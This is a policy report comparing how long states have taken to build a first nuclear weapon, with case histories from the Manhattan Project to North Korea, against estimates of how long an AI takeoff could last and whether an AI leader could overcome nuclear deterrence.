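# How long states have taken to build a first nuclear weapon, compared with the length of an AI takeoff

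## What is being compared: the time to a first nuclear weapon and the length of an AI takeoff

States that built a nuclear weapon took between about three and nearly thirty years, counted from the decision to build one. An artificial intelligence (AI) takeoff is the transition from AI at about the human level to AI far beyond it. Guesses at its length range from days to decades.

Suppose an industrial country has nuclear power stations and good physicists but no nuclear weapons. Another state, the AI leader, has a growing lead over everyone else in AI. Ministers in the first country fear that the AI leader could dictate terms to them within a few years, and they see no way to catch up. Nuclear weapons are the classic way for a weaker state to protect itself against a stronger one, so the ministers want to know whether they could build one in time.

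Writers on AI policy have begun to advise middle powers, the states that carry some weight in the world but do not lead in AI. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) sets out four scenarios for them. Forethought, a research group, recommends that they maintain a nuclear second strike, meaning the ability to retaliate after being attacked, as leverage over the AI leader. It does not recommend that they develop frontier AI themselves, because catching up with the United States looks very hard. The nuclear advice is useful for Britain or France, which already have a second strike, but most middle powers would have to start from nothing or from a civil nuclear industry.

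### The stages of a nuclear programme

In outline, a programme has five stages. The leadership decides to build a weapon. The state obtains fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a nuclear weapon needs. Scientists and engineers produce a device and then test it, though a few states have skipped the test. Finally, the armed forces acquire a weapon that an aircraft or missile can carry to its target. The stages overlap a good deal, since work on the device and on delivery can go ahead while the material accumulates. The length of a programme therefore depends more on its slowest stage than on the sum of the stages.

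Usually that is the fissile material. *Nuclear Proliferation*, Blanc's 2008 survey for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US defence research centre, describes its production as arguably the most time-intensive and expensive part of a weapons programme. Production requires large industrial plants, which few countries can build quickly. Outsiders also watch this stage most closely. Exporting countries control sales of the technology, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that civil plants are not used for weapons. These controls make it hard for a government to buy missing technology quickly or divert its civil plants in secret. Work on the device depends more on people and specialised equipment. A country with a strong scientific base starts with some of both, though Blanc expected countries with a weak one to struggle here too.

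Two countries that decide to build a nuclear weapon on the same day may therefore get one many years apart. A country's head start is called its nuclear latency, meaning how close it already is to being able to build a weapon when it has none. In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, the political scientist Scott Sagan called the question of how quickly different governments could get a weapon "both exceedingly important and poorly understood". He blamed political scientists for often ignoring the technical facts about nuclear fuel that determine the pace, and technical writers for often ignoring the politics that determine whether a state can use its technology at all.

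Breakout time, a figure often cited in news reports, is the estimated time a state needs to produce enough fissile material for one weapon. It doesn't include the time to build and test the weapon or develop a delivery system, and it assumes that the plants for producing the material already exist.

Blanc tried to measure latency directly by tracing 52 countries over 57 years and sorting them by technical potential, regardless of intention. She left out the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. Most of the countries that reached the top two of her four levels took a decade or two to get there, and she found that very few had shortened the path with technology from abroad. Many of the countries were developing nuclear power without urgency and never decided to build a bomb, so these times suggest how long preparation takes for a country that has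 not begun it, not how long it takes to build a weapon.

There are almost no historical examples of the case that matters most today, a technically advanced state that has already done much of the slow work and has a strong reason to hurry. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the political scientist Hymans lists seventeen states that committed themselves to building a nuclear explosive. By his account, only India had ready access to separated fissile material when it started. India still took ten years to reach an explosion.

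### When the clock starts and when it stops

Any statement that a bomb took so many years needs a first day and a last day, and scholars disagree about both.

The first day of a nuclear weapons project is hard to identify because governments drift towards the bomb. They fund research, keep the option open and put off the decision, often in secret. Hymans separates this exploration from pursuit, a dedicated effort to get a bomb, and starts his count at the decision to pursue. Even with this rule, the cases are hard to classify. Hymans took most of his codings from a dataset by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way, but overruled them on two countries. They had Argentina pursuing a weapon from 1978 to 1990, but Hymans, who had studied the case in detail, concluded that Argentina never had a weapons project. They had Yugoslavia only exploring in the 1970s and 1980s, but Hymans pointed to President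 Tito's direct order in 1974 to launch a project, and suspected that Singh and Way had downgraded the case because nothing came of it.

The Yugoslav case shows how a coding rule can make the success rate of nuclear weapons projects look higher than it was. If a project that fades out without producing a weapon is later reclassified as mere exploration, the remaining list contains mostly successes, and a government reading it will overestimate its own chances.

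For the end date, Hymans uses a state's first successful nuclear test or, in rare cases, the date it brought weapons into service without one. A test is at least a public event with a date. But Hymans counts North Korea's 2006 test as a failure and uses 2009 as the end date, so anyone who accepts the earlier test gets a programme three years shorter. India's 1974 explosion was officially peaceful, so it marks the end of a project to explode a nuclear device rather than the arrival of a weapon. A state may have its first usable weapon years before a test or some time after it.

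The time France took to build a bomb depends heavily on which date is used as the start. Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France discussed a bomb with ministers and officials in December 1954, and one common account dates the French decision from that meeting. In April 1958 a later prime minister, Félix Gaillard, signed an order to prepare a test for early 1960. The device exploded in February 1960, a little over five years after the meeting and twenty-two months after the order. Hymans, who seems to count in whole calendar years, gives six years from the meeting.

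Both numbers are correct, but they measure different periods. The longer one includes years in which French engineers worked towards a bomb without a formal order to explode one. The shorter one, twenty-two months, is closer to what a state needs once most of that work is done. A government that hadn't done that work would badly underestimate the time it needed if it relied on the shorter figure.

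In this report, the decision date is when a state's top leaders committed to building a nuclear weapon. The build time runs from that date to the first test, or to the first weapon if no test marked its completion.

### How long is a takeoff?

The idea that AI might pass quickly from human level to far beyond it goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good. According to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines, which could then design even better ones. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

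Bostrom, a philosopher, sorted the possible speeds into three. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. (Weeks seem to have fallen between two categories.) *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading guide to the book, gives the simple relation behind his thinking:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

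Optimization power is the effort put into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. When AI does the research, the effort grows as the AI improves. Progress speeds up if the effort grows faster than the difficulty, and slows down if the difficulty grows faster. In an earlier essay, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom wrote that the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence might be "perhaps a matter of days rather than years".

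In Bostrom's fastest category, a takeoff is over within days, too soon for any state to build a nuclear weapon. In his slowest, it lasts several decades, which is enough time even for a slow and badly run project. The exact length of the takeoff matters only in his middle category, "months or years", which covers both periods in which no country has ever built a weapon and periods in which several have. This report therefore calls a takeoff fast if it takes months or less and slow if it takes many years.

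Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, proposed a test based on economic growth, which avoids having to judge how intelligent a machine is. As Kokotajlo reports it in a note for the research group AI Impacts, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year means 100 percent. At 3 percent, a doubling takes more than twenty years. Even a "slow" takeoff would therefore make world output grow faster than it ever has in modern history, and it could still change an already unfamiliar world beyond recognition in less time than many nuclear programmes have taken.

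Kokotajlo checked estimates of world output going back thousands of years to see whether the economy had ever doubled in some period without first having doubled in a period up to four times as long. He found two apparent cases, one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the start of farming. A fast takeoff would therefore be rare, though not quite unprecedented, but the early figures are too sparse to be strong evidence. Bostrom cites the economist Robin Hanson, who used similar data to estimate that the economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. Another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time down to about two weeks, though Bostrom puts little weight on the pattern.

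A more practical objection to measuring takeoff by output is that, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out, AI may improve gradually for years while its share of the economy is too small to move the total. Suppose AI accounts for one five-thousandth of world output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3 percent a year. After two years, world output is up by about 8 percent, which looks like ordinary strong growth. In the third year it grows by about 20 percent, and in the fourth it more than doubles. By Christiano's test this takeoff is fast, because output had not doubled over any four-year period that ended before the fourth year began, yet the AI part of the economy grew at the same rate throughout.

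A defence ministry that waited for the growth statistics would have lost most of its time. Christiano's test also specifies the order of two events but not the length of the takeoff, so it gives no number of years to compare with the time taken to build a first nuclear weapon.

### A decisive lead, and the time left before it

The threatened government fears what the AI leader could do with the result of a takeoff, not the takeoff itself. The leader could gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every other state.

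It is much less clear what such a lead would consist of. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes it as enough military advantage to effectively take over the world. It leaves open how intelligent the AI would have to be, whether destroying the other side's nuclear and AI arsenals would be enough, and whether propaganda and persuasion could work without any attack. In the online discussion of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), readers disagreed about whether the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 was such a lead. One suggested that it may have been, and that the United States chose not to use it. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of a great deal of territory, much of its army and most of its industry in 1941 and 1942, and that a few bombed cities would not have crippled it. If people cannot agree about that case, they are unlikely to agree on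 when an AI lead becomes decisive.

In the same discussion, Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without such fast changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues similarly that if AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states could probably keep rough military parity. It adds that superintelligent AI would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation.

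The comparison depends on that condition. An article in Lawfare, an online magazine on law and national security, argues that the most important question is whether human-level AI breaks nuclear deterrence, and that who builds it matters less. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead could let one nuclear power disarm another. A new arsenal might be worth having if the established ones would still deter an attack, but a handful of new weapons will not protect anyone if AI can defeat even the established arsenals. The threatened state needs a deterrent, which is a nuclear force that an opponent believes could still be used against it after an attack on that force, and a first test does not provide one.

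The window is the time a state has to do all this. It opens with the first sign of a takeoff that another state could act on, and closes when the AI leader's advantage becomes decisive. The window is shorter than the takeoff if the AI leader keeps its progress secret, or if the AI has a decisive military use well before it has finished improving. It is longer if the warning comes early, or if the AI leader needs years to turn advanced software into weapons and factories. A state could also start before any clear sign, but it would then take on the expense and danger of a nuclear programme without knowing whether a takeoff was coming.

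Write W for the window, D for the delay between the sign and the decision, B for the build time, and F for the further time from a first weapon to a deterrent. The state is in time only if

D + B + F < W

If the window were three years, to take an illustrative figure, using France's twenty-two months as B would leave fourteen months for deciding and for building a force that could survive an attack. Using the five years counted from 1954, the state would be more than two years late even with no time allowed for either step. The formula also assumes that the AI leader does nothing to stop the programme.

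### The kinds of evidence

The evidence on nuclear weapons is historical. Case histories show, as far as secrecy allows, how long particular states took and what delayed them. Cross-country data show whether build times have grown or shrunk and how often projects fail, but there have been only about seventeen projects, so the results can depend on how a few disputed cases are classified. Comparing the estimates that engineers and intelligence services made in advance with what happened shows how far to trust such estimates now.

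There is no completed AI takeoff to study. Growth models can show what would follow if AI research sped itself up in a given way, but not whether it will. Measurements of AI progress show how fast systems are improving and how far ahead the leader is, but they don't show whether the same pace would hold beyond human level. We have to rely on strategic argument to judge whether an AI lead could overcome a nuclear deterrent and what an AI leader would do about a state trying to build one.

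## Case histories: the seven programmes begun before 1970

Before 1970, seven states began dedicated programmes that eventually produced a nuclear weapon: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel and India. Historians still dispute the start dates, though they have had decades to study these cases and several governments have opened part of their archives.

Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, start each programme in the year the country's highest decision-maker authorised it, which is almost the same as a decision date. For states outside the five recognised nuclear powers, they fall back on the year nuclear activity noticeably increased. Koch (2014), in *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs*, disagreed with their start years for 11 of 24 countries based on her own findings,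 but agreed on all seven countries covered here.

That agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because choosing a start year can mean choosing between several events. Both datasets start the Soviet programme in 1943, when it was a small research project. Koch dates the start of China's programme to 1956 in one appendix and 1955 in the next. Bleek addresses this problem in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) by recording plausible alternatives alongside his own codings.

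The table below gives two starting points for each state: the earliest act by its leaders that could reasonably count as a commitment to build a bomb, and the last major order before the first test or weapon. The test dates come from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

| State | First commitment | Last major order | First test or weapon | Longest build time | Shortest build time |
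|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 19 January 1942 | 28 December 1942 | 16 July 1945 | 3½ years | 2½ years |
| Soviet Union | February 1943 | 20 August 1945 | 29 August 1949 | 6½ years | 4 years |
| Britain | 3 September 1941 | January 1947 | 3 October 1952 | 11 years | just under 6 years |
| France | 26 December 1954 | April 1958 | 13 February 1960 | 5 years | 22 months |
| China | January 1955 | 1960 | 16 October 1964 | nearly 10 years | 4 to 5 years |
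| Israel | 1955 | none known | 1966 or 1967, without an acknowledged test | 12 years | 11 years |
| India | late 1964 | 1972 | 18 May 1974 | 9½ years | about 2 years |

The better column of build times to use depends on the state. In France, China and India, the late order sped up or restarted work that had gone on for years, so the longer time is the better guide to how long the bomb took. In the Soviet Union, the late order was the real commitment, so the shorter time is better. Britain has two defensible build times, which differ by five years.

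Case histories can show the order of events and their causes, but not how long a state normally takes to build a first weapon. Seven cases are too few, and most of these states worked under conditions that another state could not count on, such as a world war or a friendly government willing to supply a reactor.

All seven programmes also succeeded, but that depends partly on whose list is used. Jo and Gartzke record other programmes begun before 1970 in Germany, Japan, Sweden, Yugoslavia and Taiwan. Koch adds Australia, Switzerland and Libya, and moves the start of North Korea's programme back to 1968. Of those nine countries, only North Korea ever built a weapon. Treating the seven as typical therefore relies on Hymans's judgement that none of the nine had a dedicated project begun before 1970.

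### The United States

President Roosevelt committed the United States to a bomb in small steps. In October 1939 he approved research on uranium. The Department of Energy (2010) calls this "the first decision among many" on the way to the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the bomb. The first test came five years and nine months later, but in 1939 Roosevelt had approved only a study, not a weapon.

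On 9 October 1941 Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief science organiser, briefed him on the MAUD Report, a British study that had found a bomb feasible. Roosevelt told Bush to move as quickly as possible but to come back for permission before producing anything, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. The work was still exploratory. Bush came back in late November with a favourable American report. Roosevelt replied with a handwritten note on 19 January 1942, writing "OK" and advising Bush to keep the papers in a safe. Jo and Gartzke treat the note as the authorisation of the programme. By then the country was at war, and Bush had already put people in charge of engineering studies and pilot plants.

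The other candidate is 28 December 1942, when Roosevelt approved full-scale plants for producing fissile material. Bush's report itemised $500 million in spending, and the total investment eventually exceeded $2 billion. The Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb* does not pick a date ("No single decision created the American atomic bomb project") and describes the December approval as almost inevitable after the earlier ones. January fits the definition of a decision date better, because by December the project had already done almost a year of organised work. Counting from January, the build time is three and a half years.

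The programme was fast because it had high priority and because it paid for several methods of producing fissile material at once. Roosevelt's advisers feared that Germany was ahead, and by the spring of 1942 the project, which had earlier lacked money and had no deadlines, was well funded but short of time. It pursued several methods because nobody knew which would work on an industrial scale. A review committee under Warren Lewis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted to prioritise one method of enriching uranium and build only a small plant for a rival method. James Conant, another senior scientist, objected that the rival was the only one that might yield enough uranium for a bomb in 1944. They compromised on a medium-sized plant and continued with both methods, as well as plutonium production.

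The managers also overlapped stages that a cautious engineer would complete one at a time. The day before scientists in Chicago achieved the first controlled chain reaction, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the army, told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building reactors. He then recommended building full-scale reactors without a pilot plant. If the Chicago experiment had failed, much of this work would have been wasted.

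Bush told Roosevelt that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945, but probably not earlier. The first test came sixteen days after that period ended.

A later state would know from the start, as the Americans had not, that a bomb was possible and roughly which routes led to one, so it might hope to take less than their three and a half years. But few states could afford to build rival plants side by side, and a government that has to choose one route risks losing years if it chooses badly.

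### The Soviet Union

Soviet physicists were studying chain reactions by 1939, and the government set up a Commission on the Uranium Problem in July 1940. The German invasion of June 1941 stopped most of the work. That October a Soviet agent in London passed the MAUD Report to Moscow, where nobody acted on it. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, who wrote the main history of the Soviet project, says this was because the German army was advancing on Moscow and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the information was a trap.

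On 28 September 1942 Stalin signed a directive to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. A further decree early in 1943 put the physicist Igor Kurchatov in charge. Jo and Gartzke, citing Holloway's book, date the start of the weapons programme to a resolution of February 1943. But Holloway describes a slow research effort that was never a high priority during the war. He estimates that it employed a thousand people or fewer in early 1945, and in May of that year Kurchatov and Beria asked for only about 400 more for the main laboratory. Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* likewise separates wartime research into feasibility from the industrial effort that Stalin ordered after Hiroshima.

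In an order dated 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) created a Special Committee of nine men under Beria. It put the committee in charge of everything from the search for uranium, at home and in countries such as Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia, to "the development and production of an atomic bomb". No other organisation could interfere or ask for information without permission. The order is a much clearer commitment than the decree of 1943. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years and nine days after the order.

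Producing fissile material took most of the four years. Soviet scientists achieved their first chain reaction on 25 December 1946, sixteen months after the order. Their first production reactor did not work satisfactorily until the autumn of 1948, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, and the test followed within a year.

In August 1945 the Soviet leaders did not know where their uranium would come from and had hardly prospected for it at home. Soviet scientists searching Germany found about a hundred tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov believed had saved them a year in building the experimental reactor. In 1946 the Soviet Union found much larger deposits in its occupation zone in Germany. Stalin told Kurchatov to work on "a Russian scale" regardless of expense. According to official figures, the workforce in 1951 was over 600,000, about half of them prospecting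 for or mining uranium.

Even so, the project ran late. Kurchatov had promised a bomb for 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin that they would miss the date. The test still came sooner than the Americans expected, as their intelligence services had mostly predicted a Soviet bomb in 1952 or later.

The Department of Energy estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of Holloway's book, reports that by the best estimates the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any stolen information, which makes the saving two or three years. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in the Encyclopedia of Military Science's *Proliferation, Nuclear*, gives espionage less weight. Soviet administrators did not fully trust the stolen data and made their own scientists confirm it, and in his view the supply of raw materials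 was the main limit on the pace.

Stolen information saved Soviet scientists from exploring dead ends, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed an American design. But the Soviets still had to obtain uranium ore and repair reactor faults themselves. Even if espionage saved as much time as the highest estimate suggests, the Soviet Union would have built a bomb without it about six or seven years after Hiroshima.

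The Soviet case is also a warning about the delay before a decision, which is D in the formula for the window. Moscow had the MAUD Report in October 1941 but did not decide on an all-out effort until August 1945, a delay nearly as long as the build time. The war explains much of the delay, but not all of it. According to Carnegie Quarterly, Stalin and his closest colleagues felt no urgency even when they knew that the United States was about to test a bomb. They did not grasp how much the weapon would matter until they saw it used.

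### Britain

Britain was the first state to commit to building nuclear weapons. On 3 September 1941 Winston Churchill and the chiefs of staff resolved to give them priority, and the project began the next month under the cover name Tube Alloys. Koch dates the programme from then, as do Jo and Gartzke. Britain tested its first weapon off the Australian coast eleven years later, on 3 October 1952. By this count, it took more than three times as long as the United States.

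The count is formally correct but strange, because Britain spent part of those years helping to build the American bomb. It merged much of its effort into the Manhattan Project, and a British mission joined the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in 1943 and 1944. If a programme ends with the first bomb it helps to produce, the British one arguably ended with the American bomb of July 1945.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the partnership by barring the United States from helping the British with nuclear weapons. By the usual account, Clement Attlee's government decided in secret in January 1947 to build its own bomb. Counting from that date, Britain took five years and nine months.

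Wellerstein credits the wartime experience with making the British bomb relatively cheap. It surely made the bomb quicker to build as well, since the scientists came home having seen a bomb project succeed. But Britain still had to build its own plants and produce its own fissile material in peacetime, with an economy that the war had exhausted.

Britain took nearly two years longer than the Soviet Union to build a bomb, counting from its postwar decision, even though British scientists had worked inside the American project while Soviet scientists read stolen reports about it. The Soviet Union had started from far greater destruction, but Stalin could direct hundreds of thousands of people to the task, including prisoners from the labour camps. Two cases can't prove that labour and priority matter more than experience, but they make it hard to argue that know-how was the main thing either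 country lacked.

### France

The two French build times differ because sources disagree about whether Mendès France authorised a weapons programme at the end of 1954. Jo and Gartzke say he did so on 26 December, and that a Bureau of General Studies was set up for weapons development two days later. Other accounts describe only a discussion, which would make Gaillard's order of April 1958 the first formal commitment.

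France was among the leaders in nuclear physics in the 1940s and had a serious reactor programme by the mid-1950s. In May 1939 Frédéric Joliot-Curie and his colleagues in Paris patented a method of making explosives from nuclear reactions. Nobody dates the programme from the patent, because French politicians at the time did not know that such a device was possible.

Koch dates the programme from 1954 and classes the 1958 order as a decision to speed it up. Charles de Gaulle, who became prime minister that year, followed it with his own order to develop a military nuclear programme. Koch notes that orders to speed up a programme usually take months or years to produce results, because the government may need new buildings, staff and suppliers. A full test within twenty-two months of an order therefore implies that most of the slow work was finished or well advanced when the order came.

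The twenty-two months may still be a useful guide for a country whose scientists have spent several years on preliminary work without a political decision to build a weapon. Its government should compare its reactors and staff with those France had in 1958 rather than in 1954.

### China

Mao Zedong chaired the meeting of party leaders that launched the Chinese project. Jo and Gartzke date the meeting to 15 January 1956, citing *China Builds the Bomb* by the historians John Lewis and Xue Litai, but the year should almost certainly be 1955. Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, draws on the same book and counts nine years from the launch of the project to the test of October 1964, and Koch's list of decisions to change pace has the programme beginning in 1955. Counted from January 1955, the build time is nine years and nine months.

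China in the 1950s was poor and diplomatically isolated, but Soviet technicians helped with the project until the two governments fell out. In 1960, after the help stopped, Chinese leaders ordered a crash programme, and the first test followed between four and five years later.

Hymans reports that the bomb arrived three years ahead of its original target, even though the programme had lost Soviet assistance. The Soviet technicians may already have given the help that was hardest to replace, or the crash programme may have made up for their departure. We cannot tell from this case alone how much each mattered. Even with substantial help at the start, the state still needed nearly a decade.

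Hymans gives most of the credit to General Nie Rongzhen, who led the project and protected his experts from politics. This fits Hymans's wider theory that good management determines how fast a programme goes. Nie, who liked to say "As a manager, I am a servant," put professional skill ahead of political reliability, which was unusual under Mao.

Hymans's main evidence is the Cultural Revolution, ten years of political upheaval that Mao launched in 1966 and in which many scientists lost their posts. The unfinished nuclear submarine project suffered badly, and some of its experts ended up working on pig farms. If Nie had merely kept to his schedule, the bomb would have been due in 1967, during the upheaval. Hymans thinks that China would then probably not have had one even by the end of the decade.

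This is a guess, and Mao might have spared a bomb project that was a year from completion. But the fate of the submarine project makes the guess fairly good. If it is right, the same country with the same scientists could have taken ten years or well over twenty, depending on whether it finished before a political crisis unrelated to nuclear weapons. An average over a handful of states can't allow for accidents of that size.

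### Israel

The Israeli dates are the least certain of the seven, because Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. Jo and Gartzke date the start of the programme to 1955, when David Ben-Gurion was defence minister and a research division of the ministry was recruiting scientists for what it called a "most secret national project". They admit that the evidence for this date is circumstantial.

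The end date is no more certain. Avner Cohen, whose books Koch treats as the definitive sources, interviewed key people in the programme and concluded that Israel had its first device in 1967 and deployed weapons in 1969. Jo and Gartzke prefer 1966, when all the components were ready for assembly. The build time is therefore eleven or twelve years, or fourteen if deployment is the end point.

France was Israel's main outside supplier. In 1957 it agreed to provide the reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, and French companies also helped with the plant for separating plutonium. So small a country might not have been able to build a bomb without help on this scale, but even with it Israel took about ten years from the agreement to its first device.

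Israel's programme shows no sign of a late rush like those in France and India. Koch, working from Cohen's books, found no decision to speed it up or slow it down at any point in the 1960s. Of the seven programmes, Israel's therefore came closest to running at a steady pace throughout, although a secretive government may have hidden changes of pace.

Israel also shows the problem with dating a first weapon only by a test. In the Vela incident of September 1979, an American satellite recorded a flash over the southern oceans. No government or international body has officially declared it a nuclear explosion, but the Arms Control Association notes strong evidence from independent experts that it was one, probably carried out by Israel with South African cooperation. If they are right, and if a programme lasts until the first test, Israel took 24 years, even though it had been a nuclear power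 for over a decade by then.

### India

In late 1964, shortly after the Chinese test, Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri authorised a project to prepare an underground nuclear explosion. He described its purpose as peaceful. Shastri died in January 1966, and his successor, Indira Gandhi, cancelled the project that year. She authorised another in 1972, and India exploded the resulting device on 18 May 1974.

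Jo and Gartzke record two Indian programmes several years apart, while Koch records a single programme that began in 1964 and accelerated in 1972. Hymans also counts from the 1964 start and gets ten years, which he presents as a good performance by a capable scientific bureaucracy. Counting only from the second authorisation would give about two years and could rank India alongside France as one of the fastest programmes in history.

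India had separated fissile material within reach when it started, so obtaining the material, the slowest stage of most programmes, does not explain why the programme took ten years. Politics explains more, because the project had a prime minister's backing for only three to four of those years, a year or two in the mid-1960s and about two in the 1970s. For the rest of the decade, no one in the top leadership wanted an explosion.

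India needed more than three or four years of work. A group at the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, the country's main nuclear laboratory, kept developing nuclear explosives from 1967 to 1971 without official authorisation. Jo and Gartzke mention this in a footnote, citing the historian George Perkovich, but leave those years out of their count because the government had not approved the work. That is reasonable for dating a government's decisions, but it is a serious omission when estimating how long the work takes, because the scientists who received the order in 1972 had never really stopped working on explosives.

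India and France each completed a weapon soon after the final order because their specialists had already done much of the work before the politicians decided. The French specialists had some political encouragement throughout, while the Indian group carried on after a prime minister had told the country's scientists to stop. A foreign government watching only for formal decisions would have missed several years of progress in either country.

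After the 1974 explosion, India held back from making a weapon and let its capabilities grow slowly. Jo and Gartzke count it as a nuclear-armed state only from 1988, when it had components ready for quick assembly. That was about 24 years after Shastri's authorisation.

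## Case histories: the ten programmes begun from 1970 on

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in March 1970. States that started building a bomb after that usually had to hide the work from inspectors, suppliers or their own allies. Hymans lists ten dedicated programmes begun between 1970 and 2001. Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea built a weapon. Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil, Iraq and Syria never did, and Iran's case is still open.

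A government that decided today to build a nuclear weapon would work under conditions closer to those of these ten programmes than to those of the 1940s. It might have better engineers and more money than most of them had, so their times could overstate how long it would need. But inexperience alone doesn't explain those times, because eight of the ten had run at least a research reactor for years before the decision, and the other two, Libya and North Korea, got a reactor soon afterwards.

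### Pakistan

Zulfikar Ali Bhutto became president of Pakistan in December 1971, just after the country had lost its eastern half, now Bangladesh, in a war with India. In January 1972 he gathered the leading scientists in Multan and told them he wanted a bomb. Pakistan first tested one on 28 May 1998, twenty-six years and four months later.

Dating Pakistan's first weapon by its 1998 test badly overstates the build time. Pakistan tested within seventeen days of India's test on 11 May, so its weapons must have been ready long before. Pakistani scientists have since claimed that they could have exploded a device by about 1984. The United States was then paying Pakistan for its help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and a test would have put that money at risk. In October 1990 President George H. W. Bush declined to certify to Congress that Pakistan had no nuclear device, and most of the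 aid stopped. Hymans's figure of eighteen years for the programme also puts its end in 1990. The build time is therefore between twelve and eighteen years, depending on how much one trusts the scientists' claim.

Much of Pakistan's progress depended on A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist who had worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium for power stations. Khan came home at the end of 1975 with stolen designs for enrichment centrifuges and a list of the firms that made the parts. The government soon gave him his own laboratory. His agents bought equipment from companies in several European countries, and the laboratory was producing highly enriched uranium within about a decade of his return.

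We can't tell from these dates how much time Khan saved, because nobody knows how Pakistan would have managed without him. But its other route, plutonium, was going badly. Pakistan had planned to separate plutonium in a plant bought from France, but France withdrew from the contract in 1978 under American pressure. Pakistan's own reactor for producing plutonium started up only in 1998. Without Khan, the government would surely have pushed that reactor harder, but getting enough material could easily have taken until the 1990s. American officials also believe that China gave Pakistan a weapon design in the early 1980s, so some of the credit for the pace belongs to China.

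### South Africa

South Africa was the fastest of the ten. Prime Minister John Vorster approved work on nuclear explosives in 1974, officially for peaceful uses such as mining. Hymans counts five years from that approval to the completion of the first device in 1979. South Africa has never acknowledged a test.

Five years is a better figure for South Africa's build time than the less than two years obtained by counting from 1978, when the government adopted a strategy of nuclear deterrence. The engineers had nearly finished by then. They had been building an enrichment plant since the early 1970s, and in 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed a test site they had prepared in the Kalahari desert. The five-year figure still leaves out enrichment research done in the 1960s.

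South Africa had its own uranium and a good scientific establishment. It stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1991, so inspectors had no right to visit its enrichment plant. Many industrial countries today could match South Africa's scientific expertise, but nearly all have signed the treaty and would have to leave it or deceive inspectors to build a weapon.

South Africa had only six finished weapons when President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme in 1989, ten years after its first device. It later dismantled them (Knox and Squassoni 2021). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The History of Nuclear Proliferation* names Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as other countries that gave up nuclear arms, but these three had inherited theirs from the Soviet Union.

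### North Korea

Estimates of how long North Korea took to build a weapon range from under four years to forty-one. Koch dates the start of the programme to 1968, forty-one years before the second test, in May 2009. Hymans dates it to 1980, twenty-six years before the first test, in October 2006, and twenty-nine before the second, which he considers the first to succeed. The shortest defensible count is three years and nine months, from 10 January 2003, when North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to the first test.

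Part of the delay is explained by a 1994 agreement in which North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze held until late 2002, when American officials said that North Korea had admitted to enriching uranium for weapons. North Korea denied this, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes, but it reopened its plutonium plants and expelled the inspectors.

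Without the eight frozen years, Hymans's count for North Korea is still eighteen years to the first test or twenty-one to the second. The subtraction is rough, since other work probably continued during the freeze. North Korea had also kept spent reactor fuel from before 1994, so it didn't have to start again in 2003. The short final stretch resembles the French one after 1958, when most of the slow work was already done.

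Unlike Hymans, the Council on Foreign Relations counts North Korea's 2006 test as a success, though the explosion was much weaker than North Korea had told China to expect. The disagreement may matter less to a government trying to frighten an opponent than to someone compiling a dataset. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions within a week of the test, and few governments afterwards were willing to assume that North Korea had no bomb.

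### The six programmes that ended without a weapon

The start years and lengths below come from Hymans's chart of the seventeen programmes.

| State | Start | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | 1970 | 33 years | A bargain with the United States and Britain |
| South Korea | 1970 | 8 years | Pressure from its American ally |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | 13 years | Lack of progress |
| Brazil | 1978 | 12 years | A civilian government |
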